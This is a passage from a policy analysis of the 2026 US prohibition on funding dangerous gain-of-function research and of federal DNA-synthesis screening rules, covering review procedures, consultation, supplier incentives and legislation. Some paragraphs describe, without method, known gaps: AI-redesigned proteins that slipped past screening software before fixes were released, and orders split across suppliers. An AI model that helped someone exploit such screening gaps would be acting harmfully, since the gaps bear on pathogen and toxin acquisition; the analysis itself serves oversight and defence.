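The replacement was more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July. It has a two-part test for dangerous gain-of-function research. First, the work must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

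- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist useful drugs or other measures, or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

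Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak, large losses in farming or the spread of dangerous knowledge. The government will not fund research that meets both parts, in the United States or abroad. A footnote includes creating mirror organisms in the first outcome. These would be microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that make up natural life. Some scientists fear that immune systems could not fight them. Nobody has made one, and scientists disagree about whether it is too early for a ban.

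The policy has a second category, "potential" dangerous research, which could produce one of the outcomes and cause serious harm. The government can fund this research if reviewers conclude that it is not dangerous research. "Potential" means that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, so an outcome that is technically possible but very unlikely does not count.

Most of the list comes from the Fink report, and the 2012 policy already used nearly the same seven outcomes. The rules have changed in which organisms they cover, who reviews the work and what happens to a project that meets the definition.

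| Policy | Organisms covered | Main reviewer | Could the government fund the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 15 listed agents | The institution | Yes, with steps to reduce risk |
| 2017 | Pathogens made both highly transmissible and highly virulent | A health department committee | Yes, if the committee's criteria allowed |
| 2024 (never in force) | Listed agents and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution and federal agencies | Yes, after review |
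| 2026 | Any biological agent | One federal review body | No, if the work is dangerous |

"Any biological agent" includes microbes that can harm any living thing or spoil food, water or equipment, such as a mould that rots bread. Only the second part of the test excludes research on such a mould from the prohibition, so the prohibition's scope depends heavily on how reviewers interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

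Drug resistance is a difficult case. A company or university that develops an antibiotic normally exposes bacteria to it to see how resistance arises, which means deliberately looking for the third outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration wants similar information about new antiviral drugs. If the bacteria cause tuberculosis, one reviewer might see a routine step towards a medicine and another the creation of an untreatable strain. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm, but the policy gives no method for doing so.

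### How the review works, and the penalties

Under the U.S. Government policy, a project passes through these steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether a proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If the work may qualify, the scientist and an institutional review entity analyse its risks and benefits. The entity needs at least five members with life-science expertise and no conflict of interest.
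3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the institution writes a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous research.
4. A single federal body reviews the project and makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days and within 30 in urgent cases.
5. The institution checks the project at least once a year. If it may have become dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

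Institutions must also appoint an official contact, train researchers every year and report privately funded work of this kind to their main federal funder. The reporting duty affects drug companies that hold federal life-science grants, though agencies will treat the reports as proprietary information where appropriate. The policy only encourages companies without federal money to adopt similar checks, but not doing so may affect their chances of future grants and contracts. A full ban on private work would need a new law. GAO, Congress's auditor, lists bills from early 2025 that would ban some grants or create an independent board to approve risky research.

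The government calls the federal body an "independent third-party" reviewer. The funding agencies set it up, and both officials and outside experts may serve on it, so it is independent of any one agency's funding decision but not of the government. It must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, which the 2017 committee did not have to do. It can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is not dangerous. This would help catch projects that nobody refers for review, which was the main gap in the 2017 framework.

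Penalties for institutions and individuals include the immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal life-science money. A false declaration can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times what it lost to fraud. A law firm's analysis carried by Mondaq (2026) advises institutions to prepare defensible procedures for distinguishing dangerous work from potentially dangerous work, because the distinction determines whether a project can get funding.

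Scientists can lose their careers for failing to recognise dangerous research, but lose only some months if they wrongly flag a safe project, so most would flag a doubtful case. If, hypothetically, agencies considered 5,000 proposals a year that involved a microbe, and scientists flagged one in ten, the new body would have 500 cases a year, compared with three in the first four years of the 2017 framework. It could not examine that many closely without a large staff, so clear guidance matters even to people who want strict review.

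### Purely computational work

The prohibition allows scientists to design a new biological agent with software, or to develop an AI model that does so, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person takes part. A proposal to make the design in a laboratory is subject to the same rules as any other experiment. The White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

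There is a good argument for restricting laboratory work but not computing. Most designs do not work, so a ban on computing would stop a large amount of drug research to prevent a small number of dangerous results, and a funding agency would struggle to tell one model from another. But a design that did work would itself be dangerous knowledge, and the policy elsewhere treats the spread of such knowledge as a serious harm. The exemption leaves that risk to other measures, such as checks on DNA orders and limits on access to models. The 2024 policy had encouraged institutions to oversee certain high-risk models without requiring it.

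### Whom the government consulted

The White House science office approved the policy, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). Neither the policy nor the official announcements mention advice from the biosecurity board, a draft for public comment or meetings with researchers. Officials may have consulted people privately, and federal agencies certainly took part, but there is no public record of what any outside expert advised. The law did not require a comment period, because the policy sets conditions on grants.

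NIH consulted far more openly on another policy during the same months. Since September 2025 it has been replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with a biosafety policy for all hazardous biological research. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* reports that the agency held six regional listening sessions and received more than 200 comments before it wrote a draft. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) then gave the public from 19 August to 19 October to respond to the text. Both policies affect the same laboratories, but the gain-of-function policy carries harsher penalties.

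Officials have promised to consult on the prohibition after issuing it. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) said the agency would work with the biomedical research community on implementation. Under the policy, agencies are to coordinate with "relevant stakeholders" while they write guidance, which the president's staff must clear. Researchers can therefore influence how agencies interpret the policy's definitions, but they had no public opportunity to change the definitions themselves.

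The guidance is overdue under the government's main deadline. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, which end on 16 January 2027. NIH has used the shorter period. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among changes awaiting NIH guidance. The same list showed that NIH had issued guidance on DNA orders on 13 November, eight days after the White House released its policy on those orders.

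The delay affects the suspended projects most. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says they will stay on hold until the guidance and the review body both exist. By then, some had been suspended for more than a year, and nobody had yet decided whether they were dangerous under the new definition.

### The case for the prohibition

Bhattacharya mainly argues that agencies should not assess their own funding decisions. The record of the 2017 framework supports him, since a committee that sees only what agencies choose to send cannot correct their judgement. He also argues that scientists must accept responsibility for the risks they create. HHS says the policy is based on the possible consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens, and that work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests can continue.

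The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) defends the policy for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky pathogen research. He welcomes the end of federal support for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He supports making the lead scientist responsible, because that person can foresee an experiment's results better than any official. He also supports requiring someone at each university to know what its laboratories are doing. As evidence of the danger, he cites the influenza virus that reappeared in 1977, perhaps because of a poorly weakened vaccine. That case is evidence that research can start a pandemic, but it is weaker evidence for this particular ban, because the 1977 virus was an old human strain and nobody had set out to make it more dangerous.

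Scientists who oppose the ban reply that it gives up knowledge that would help in an outbreak. Infectious disease and biosafety experts told Infection Control Today (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026) that limiting carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for new threats. How much knowledge would be lost is disputed, as it was in 2012. The Gryphon study found that gain-of-function experiments had some benefits that other methods could not easily provide, but nobody has shown that the bird flu experiments prevented an outbreak.

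### Vague scope and the chilling effect

Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, has campaigned for tighter control of this research since the bird flu papers, which gives his criticism particular weight. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which reproduces the opening of the *Science* story, he says officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". A lenient reviewer could decide that almost no experiment has serious enough consequences to fall under the policy, while a strict one could stop routine work on common infections.

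Wain-Hobson answers that no list can anticipate everything scientists will try, so people need to consider uncertain cases one at a time. That is right, and the select agent list shows the weakness of a rule that covers only the organisms officials have thought of. But reviewers need shared criteria to judge individual cases consistently, and the policy so far lacks them. Good guidance with worked examples could meet most of Lipsitch's objection. The 2017 definition, based on whether a pathogen would be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, shows that a rule can be fairly specific without a list.

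Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government meant the policy to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. According to 虎嗅网, she also points out that scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. Allen Segal, another critic in the same story, worries that heavy reporting duties and penalties will drive researchers away from valuable work.

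Wain-Hobson asks, "Why would the NIH want to chill infectious disease research?" This is a fair reply to Gronvall's claim about motive, since NIH pays for such research and she offers little evidence for the claim. But researchers may avoid a field because of a five-year penalty even if nobody intended that, and officials have already suspended tuberculosis and antibody projects far from the experiments that caused the original alarm. A scientist who gets an unexpected result must stop and report it, and the penalty is for failing to recognise and report it. This helps honest researchers only if they can tell which results they must report.

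The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many of the affected scientists, made a similar complaint about broad definitions and high penalties. Wain-Hobson replies that the policy's categories come from the Fink report. That does not answer the complaint, because the Fink committee wanted those experiments discussed, and its categories may be too broad for the 2026 policy, which withholds money from them.

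He also argues that the society should have been the government's natural partner but disqualified itself through "prevarication and defense of privilege". This is the strongest argument for writing the rule without the scientists it would bind. If a group always opposes limits on its members, officials learn little from hearing it oppose another one. But they can discount its view on whether to have a ban and still use its members' knowledge of where the wording would catch harmless work. The CDC used this kind of knowledge when it kept the botulinum bacteria in its top security tier because laboratories had explained how the proposed change would confuse them. Lipsitch, who favours strict rules, could just as easily have pointed out the vague wording before publication.

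### Answers to the five questions

Between 2004 and 2024, the government consulted virologists, security specialists, ethicists and members of the public, though a much smaller group took part in the early decisions on the bird flu papers. It is not publicly known which outside experts, if any, officials consulted on the 2026 policy. Tuberculosis researchers and drug developers had the most to add, since the suspensions had already shown that a broad definition would affect them.

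The timing of expert consultation improved after 2011 and then worsened in 2025. In 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the experiments only after they were finished. The 2014 pause gave outside experts about three years to influence the permanent policy before it was written. In 2025 officials suspended projects and published the policy for judging them more than a year later, with detailed guidance still to come.

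The board's advice did not bind officials, who made every decision except the final choice about the 2011 papers. Journal editors made that choice after waiting for the government's view. Under the 2026 policy, the funding agency decides, but it cannot fund potentially dangerous work until the federal body has reviewed it. The White House controls the guidance that agencies give.

Secrecy was hardest to handle in 2012, when the board could hear intelligence but could not explain how it affected the vote. The 2026 policy protects confidential information but requires reviewers' names and yearly reports. This is a better balance if agencies carry it out. The policy also bars people with conflicts of interest from both the institutional and federal reviews, which reduces bias but, in a small field, may exclude the people who understand an experiment best. Institutions do not have to include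 anyone from the local community on their review entity, whereas NIH required outsiders on local biosafety committees from 1978.

The 2014 pause stopped 11 projects for up to three years, and the 2025 suspensions have held up about 40, many of them on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Nobody has counted the projects that scientists decided not to propose. The benefit would be preventing a pandemic. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, stopping even one laboratory's work on the most dangerous viruses would have a large benefit, while on Fouchier's it would have almost none. Neither estimate covers work on tuberculosis drugs or antibodies, so the part of the prohibition that is easiest to justify is much smaller than the part that has caused most of the disruption so far.

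## Screening DNA orders in the United States

In July 2026 the US government stopped paying for the most dangerous gain-of-function experiments but did not restrict design work done on computers. A design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the DNA, so the next point where a government can intervene is the DNA order. Most laboratories buy long stretches of DNA by sending the sequence as a text file to a supplier, which can make and deliver a gene-length piece in about a week. Each letter in the file stands for one nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA and RNA.

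Some suppliers have screened DNA orders voluntarily since the 2000s. On 5 November 2026, a White House policy called NSTM-6 made screening a condition of federal research money. The large DNA suppliers asked for binding rules and want broader ones than they got, whereas drug companies had resisted inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

### How a supplier checks an order

Suppliers screen both the sequence and the customer. Software compares each short segment of the sequence with a database of genetic material from pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches. The supplier also confirms every customer's identity, and checks much more closely anyone who orders a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA that a screening rule treats as contributing to a pathogen's or toxin's danger. Recent government and industry rules agree on these two levels of customer checks, according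 to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*.

Suppliers can still fill a flagged order, since vaccine and diagnostics developers have good reasons to order pathogen genes. An employee must first find out who the customer is and what the material is for. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a body of researchers from companies, universities and government, gives examples of acceptable evidence. Registration with the select agent programme can be enough by itself, but a grant number or research plan needs other supporting evidence. If the supplier cannot confirm a legitimate purpose, it should refuse the order, and it may tell the FBI.

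The supplier pays for screening. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall says in a story carried by the Missouri radio station KBIA that genes keep getting cheaper to make while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Software can do most of the work, but each near-match takes up a highly paid employee's time. Thorough checks also annoy customers, so a supplier that cares only about profit has a reason to screen less carefully.

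A hypothetical example shows how near-matches can produce many false flags. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which 1,000 contain a sequence of concern. If the software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other orders, it produces 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about nine in ten flags concern harmless DNA. Reviewing each flag for half an hour would occupy about three full-time employees. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false flags, but about half of the remaining flags would still be false. Nearly all the correct flags would also concern legitimate research, such as vaccine development.

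### The suppliers' protocol and the 2010 guidance

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that a person could obtain a virus without a sample of it. Private groups responded first, developing screening software in the mid-2000s that suppliers could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended federal guidance on screening (*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*).

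*Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, defended voluntary rules at the time, arguing that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when a technology moves quickly. It favored industry guidelines, with government policies that encouraged companies to follow them.

In 2009, five companies that held most of the gene-synthesis capacity formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and issued a common protocol. Members agreed to check orders against a shared database of regulated pathogens. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* reports that the protocol allowed them to supply genes from those pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and companies doing legitimate research.

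The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009 and received 22 comments in 60 days. The American Association for the Advancement of Science also held a meeting to collect views. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) includes the government's replies to the comments, so readers can see which arguments it accepted.

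Officials tended to accept comments about how the business operates. The draft had recommended screening only orders of at least 200 base pairs (pairs of nucleotides). A few commenters wanted to raise the limit to 1,000, but more said that the 200-base-pair limit had no scientific basis and that most suppliers already screened every order, so officials removed it. They also stopped listing unusually large or repeated orders as a warning sign after suppliers and customers explained that such orders were routine.

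Officials rejected most requests for new systems. Some commenters wanted a government list of approved customers, but officials replied that new legitimate customers appear all the time and that companies would have to share their customer lists. Others wanted a wider definition of dangerous sequences. Officials refused this too, and experts still disagree about the reasons they gave.

### The 2024 framework

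The guidance stayed voluntary, and HHS did not revise it until October 2023. The new version recommended checking segments of 50 nucleotides instead of 200. It also covered benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory.

In an April 2024 framework, the White House science office told recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed six practices, including checking sequences and customers. The government did not verify the declarations, and customers had no duty to investigate them. By 20 December 2024, 12 suppliers from four countries had posted declarations on a website run by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

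The first of the framework's two stages used 200-nucleotide segments and lists of regulated organisms. The second, planned for 13 October 2026, would have cut the segments to 50 nucleotides and added known harmful sequences from any organism, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 required the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but officials took 18 months. Eleven days before the October deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers still lacked the promised guidance on applying the wider definition.

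### What NSTM-6 requires

The new policy keeps the link to research money and adds outside testing and penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, sets out the main terms:

- Purchases. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
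- Checks. To qualify, suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- Machines. A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
- Tests. NIST will write the standards, keep the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test suppliers and software by trying to get past them.
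- Reporting. The screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve.
- Penalties. These resemble the penalties in the gain-of-function policy, including up to five years without federal funding. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The government will phase in the policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. Biosecurity experts gave it qualified praise. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* news story, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says the policy will make misuse harder. But he also sees a gap, because the policy does not require checks on pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides and a customer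 can spread orders over several suppliers. Gronvall worries about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require it.

Funding may be the policy's weakest point. NIST has to write standards, verify software and run tests within a year, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". NIST's earlier screening work was a two-year pilot funded only until the 2025 financial year. Congress did not pass a 2024 bill that would have authorised $5 million a year to continue that work. If NIST cannot verify enough software in time, officials will have to delay the rule or let laboratories run short of approved suppliers.

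### The workshops behind the standards

An October 2023 executive order on AI directed NIST to work with industry on screening standards. NIST funded EBRC to run the consultation, which included six two-hour online workshops between April and August 2024 and a two-day meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, in September. DNA suppliers, developers of screening software, researchers, officials and security specialists took part. Most sessions opened with short talks, and participants then discussed prepared questions and wrote comments in shared worksheets.

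A planning committee advised EBRC and NIST on the workshop topics. Besides EBRC staff, it had 12 members. Five came from NIST and the health department, and the others came from the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, the screening-software company Aclid, a national laboratory, a policy consultancy and the research organisations Battelle and MITRE. None came from a university or drug company, although scientists at both order DNA, so customers had a place in the workshops but less say over the topics.

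Participants' practical knowledge improved the advice. For example, they concluded that the supplier should verify the account holder, who would be responsible for knowing which laboratory member ordered what. Security specialists might want every scientist to have a personal account with the supplier, but participants pointed out that students come and go, that laboratories would share passwords anyway, and that one account lets the head of a laboratory see what everyone orders.

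Participants also agreed that someone should test the suppliers themselves. Testing only the software shows little about a supplier's screening, because the supplier can change the settings of good software in ways that make it miss orders it should flag. Participants accepted suppliers' declarations for the time being because no federal agency had both the authority and the ability to check them.

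Participants disagreed about customers who stop replying to a supplier's questions. Some thought this suspicious enough to report to the FBI, since the customer might be looking for a less careful supplier. Others said that busy people miss emails or lose interest in one sequence out of many. Another proposal would have given trusted researchers a certificate that let them skip repeated checks. This would save vaccine researchers time, but critics said it would make certificate holders a target for fraud and favour well-funded laboratories.

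The workshops' views and the final policy can be compared on several points.

| Question | Workshops, 2024 | NSTM-6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks suppliers? | Suppliers declare compliance; outside tests later | NIST tests them |
| Who keeps the list of dangerous sequences? | No central database yet; agree on criteria first | NIST |
| How long do suppliers keep records? | At least three years | At least eight years |
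| When do they report an order? | Opinions differed; suppliers need a guide | NIST will standardise timelines and procedures |

The 2026 text adopted the call for outside testing and clearer reporting, and went further than participants had on records and the central list. The first two changes cannot be credited to the workshops alone, because EBRC also wrote to the White House after the 2025 order, and its *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) recommended ways to assess screening and regular updates to the standards. Weathers (2025), in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, also warned officials that synthetic DNA without proper screening and oversight could create major risks to national security. The 50-nucleotide threshold came from the 2023 guidance. Workshop participants thought it feasible, though some feared it would hurt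 companies that store computer data in DNA.

One omission began at the workshops, where participants discussed customers who divide an order among suppliers, a gap that Esvelt criticised two years later. They gave the problem low priority because detecting split orders would mean pooling confidential orders from competing companies, and they doubted that suppliers would agree. Suppliers know best how hard pooling would be, but they also have a commercial reason not to share customer data. For an independent view, a regulator could have asked someone to build and test a system in which a neutral body compares orders without seeing who placed them.

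### What counts as a sequence of concern

The simplest definition of a sequence of concern relies on lists of regulated organisms and toxins. The 2024 framework counted a sequence if its best match came from an organism or toxin on the select agent list or the export-control list, unless the sequence also occurred in something unregulated. Suppliers can apply this rule consistently and defend it to customers who object. But most genes in a listed bacterium do nothing harmful, and some genes in unlisted organisms can do serious damage. EBRC's participants thought lists were probably good enough for viruses but much worse for bacteria, fungi and protozoa.

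The alternative to checking orders against lists is to judge what a sequence does. Commenters proposed this in 2010, and HHS answered that nobody knew enough about how pathogens cause disease to write criteria that every supplier would apply in the same way. That was a fair reason to keep the lists then, but it has weakened as biologists have catalogued the functions of more genes. However, EBRC still found the problem unsolved in 2024.

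Forty of the participants rated nine criteria that might determine a sequence's level of concern, from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (essential). The scale of possible harm averaged 4.4 and the type of harm 4.3. Common use in biotechnology averaged 3.0, the second-lowest score. Some pieces of dangerous viruses are everyday laboratory tools, so a definition that gave this criterion little weight would produce many needless checks. Customers would probably have rated it higher than suppliers and security specialists did.

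Drug development raises a similar problem. Participants disagreed about whether screening should cover genes for the enzymes that make a drug or toxin. These genes can look almost the same as harmless ones, so including them would cause many false alarms, but leaving them out would ignore one way to make a dangerous substance.

When NIST built a test for screening software, it had to deal with conflicting federal guidance on which sequences to flag. The health department's guidance allowed developers not to flag harmless sequences from listed organisms, and their software did not flag them. NIST's first test followed the White House definition, so it counted those results as mistakes. In October 2024 the White House accepted that suppliers could exempt sequences with no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's advice to suppliers (2025). NIST also wrote a second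 test with 500 clearly dangerous and 500 clearly harmless sequences, and every developer that took part passed.

NIST's researchers proposed that, to pass the test, software must catch at least 95% of the dangerous sequences and classify at least 75% of all sequences correctly. A program that caught 475 of the 500 dangerous sequences would therefore pass if it cleared only 275 of the 500 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 45%. Nobody at the workshops objected. Giving priority to avoiding misses is reasonable, but a supplier whose software performed like that on real orders would be overwhelmed by flags. The 75% mark therefore gives honest customers little protection, which leaves market pressure on suppliers to limit false alarms.

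A list based on function would also be an information hazard, since it would save an attacker the work of searching the scientific literature. Developers handle this risk in different ways. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, offers free screening software with an open database that mostly repeats public information. SecureDNA, another developer, converts its database into coded fragments that a supplier can match against an order but cannot read.

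NSTM-6 puts NIST in charge of the list. Workshop participants had doubted that a central list was practical because the government lacked the mandate and money to maintain one and might be unable to share parts of it with foreign suppliers. Software developers had also spent years on their own databases. The policy provides the mandate but leaves the other problems to NIST, which will need biologists who work with these genes every day to identify entries that do more harm than good.

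### Redesigned proteins and a repair before publication

In October 2025 a study in *Science* reported that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past the software that suppliers use to screen orders. It did not show that the designs would be dangerous. The researchers had told software developers about the problem. EBRC, which described an early version of the work, says that some developers updated their tools and that detection improved. The companies released their fixes before the paper appeared, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times.

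The researchers reported the weakness in the screening software directly to the few companies that could fix it. A formal consultation could not have worked as well, because public comments would have advertised the weakness and an advisory committee would have had no power over the software. The fix depended on the researchers choosing to warn the developers and the developers choosing to respond, and neither had a legal duty to do so. Each DNA supplier also has to install the update. NIST's planned tests could identify suppliers that have not, if NIST adds AI-designed sequences to the tests.

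### Why large suppliers want regulation

Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his industry, unusually, is asking the government to regulate it. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away, and a competitor that skips it may win the order. He adds that one careless supplier can undo everyone else's work. To offset the competitive disadvantage, Gronvall wants to require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, so that screening would bring in customers.

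This argument also suits the firms that make it. Large suppliers already have the software and staff, and they can spread fixed costs over more orders. If a compliant system cost $300,000 a year, it would add 30 cents to each order for a supplier with a million orders a year and $30 for one with 10,000. Small suppliers might leave the market, and prices could rise for everyone. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) supports enforceable requirements but lists regulatory capture among the main challenges.

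Companies that sell screening software have an even more direct interest than the suppliers, because the rule requires suppliers to use a verified screener. One such company sat on the planning committee for the NIST workshops. Rules for benchtop machines may also help mail-order suppliers, since a machine in the customer's laboratory competes with them. The benchtop rules are justified on security grounds, but a regulator should not rely on mail-order suppliers alone for advice on how strict to make them.

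*Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, published in February 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), supports screening for the whole market. AEI is a think tank that generally favours free markets and is usually sceptical of regulation. It should be quick to notice a rule that mainly protects large firms, so its support is some evidence that universal screening does not. The paper cites a Senate bill that would cover every supplier selling to US customers and subject them to audits and adversarial tests, in which testers try to get a dangerous order through. Large firms could fail these tests publicly, so they would have little reason to want them if their only aim were to burden rivals.

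The case for screening does not depend on trusting suppliers' motives. Commenters on the 2010 guidance asked officials to recommend screening every order, partly because most suppliers already did so. The change cost those suppliers nothing but also closed a gap, so motives alone are a poor guide to whether a rule is useful. Suppliers could still capture the rules through details such as the price of certification or a standard that only one company's software can meet. NSTM-6 requires more than the declarations that suppliers posted in 2024, including longer records and outside testing, which is some evidence against capture so far. If NIST approves free software such as the IBBIS program and keeps testing cheap, small suppliers should be able to comply.

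### Buyers without federal money

The biggest gap in NSTM-6 is that it covers only people who take federal research money. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That figure understates the problem, since someone planning an attack would have no reason to buy DNA with a grant. The policy would affect that person only if it led suppliers to screen every customer.

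Some suppliers will screen all customers' orders, because one procedure may be simpler than two. The policy encourages this, but NTI notes that it has no enforcement mechanism. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also withdraw the policy, as the current one did with the 2024 framework.

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists and public figures published an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. They asked for one national standard and for action in the current session of Congress. The signatories included life-sciences researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials, according to *Open Letter* (2026) in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can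 Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

AI companies also stand to gain from screening. According to ChinaTalk, the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and only lightly on AI developers. An AI executive's signature is therefore weak evidence that screening is worth the burden, though the executive may be sincerely worried. Support from scientists who order DNA is stronger evidence, because they would face the delays.

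The main Senate bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. NIST would run a place to test biosecurity tools, and the government would review its existing biosecurity powers for gaps. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

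NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. Its version would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, which partly answers the objection that regulation cannot keep up with the technology. Gammack also supports a federal law, because California is considering its own screening bill and he expects different state rules to be hard to administer and easy to get around.

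A US law would still leave most of the world's suppliers for other governments to regulate. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. About a third of the suppliers are in China. Mehta and Hopkins think US rules could spread abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. But this would not affect suppliers that serve only their own region.

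### The five questions for DNA screening

The government consulted suppliers, software developers and biosecurity specialists closely. Customers had less influence. Drug companies rarely appear in the record, although they depend on quick deliveries and would have to explain confidential projects whenever an order was flagged. EBRC did hear that customers may resist questions because they worry about their intellectual property.

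Consultation came at different stages. Commenters in 2010 could criticise a full draft. EBRC's workshops began the month the 2024 framework came out, too late to change its design, and dealt mainly with how to apply it. They were more useful for the 2026 policy, which officials wrote after two years of work on tests and definitions had become available.

Officials made every decision and could ignore the experts' advice. The health department led an interagency group in 2010, and the White House was in charge in 2024 and 2026. This arrangement let the government act without Congress, but it also meant that a change of president in January 2025 left DNA suppliers unsure for almost two years which rules would apply.

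Secrets were easier to protect in DNA screening than in the weapons treaties because the parties could share a weakness privately and fix it. Some secrecy is also useful in the finished system. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want disclosures to stay vague enough that an attacker cannot tell which supplier might let an order through. But customers and Congress need to know whether the tests work, so NIST could publish industry-wide results and give each supplier its own results privately.

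Workshop participants favoured IBBIS as the body to run the tests. IBBIS also makes screening software, but participants decided that this conflict of interest was acceptable because the software is free. NSTM-6 avoids the conflict by giving the job to NIST, which sells no screening software.

Screening takes staff time, delays orders and loses sales to suppliers that do not screen. British and European officials have tried to put figures on such burdens. The benefits are harder to measure. Suppliers have differed so widely in what they report to the FBI that a count of refused orders would mean little. Common reporting rules and NIST's tests should produce better data from 2027. Progress can be measured against Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, without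 making DNA slow or expensive for legitimate buyers to obtain.

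## DNA screening and biotechnology law in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The US government tied DNA screening to federal research money. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory throughout the EU. Researchers have estimated that the benefits of compulsory screening would be several times larger than its costs, but the result depends heavily on a guess about how likely an accident or attack is to cause a pandemic. Hardly anyone attempted such estimates before the earlier biosecurity rules took effect.

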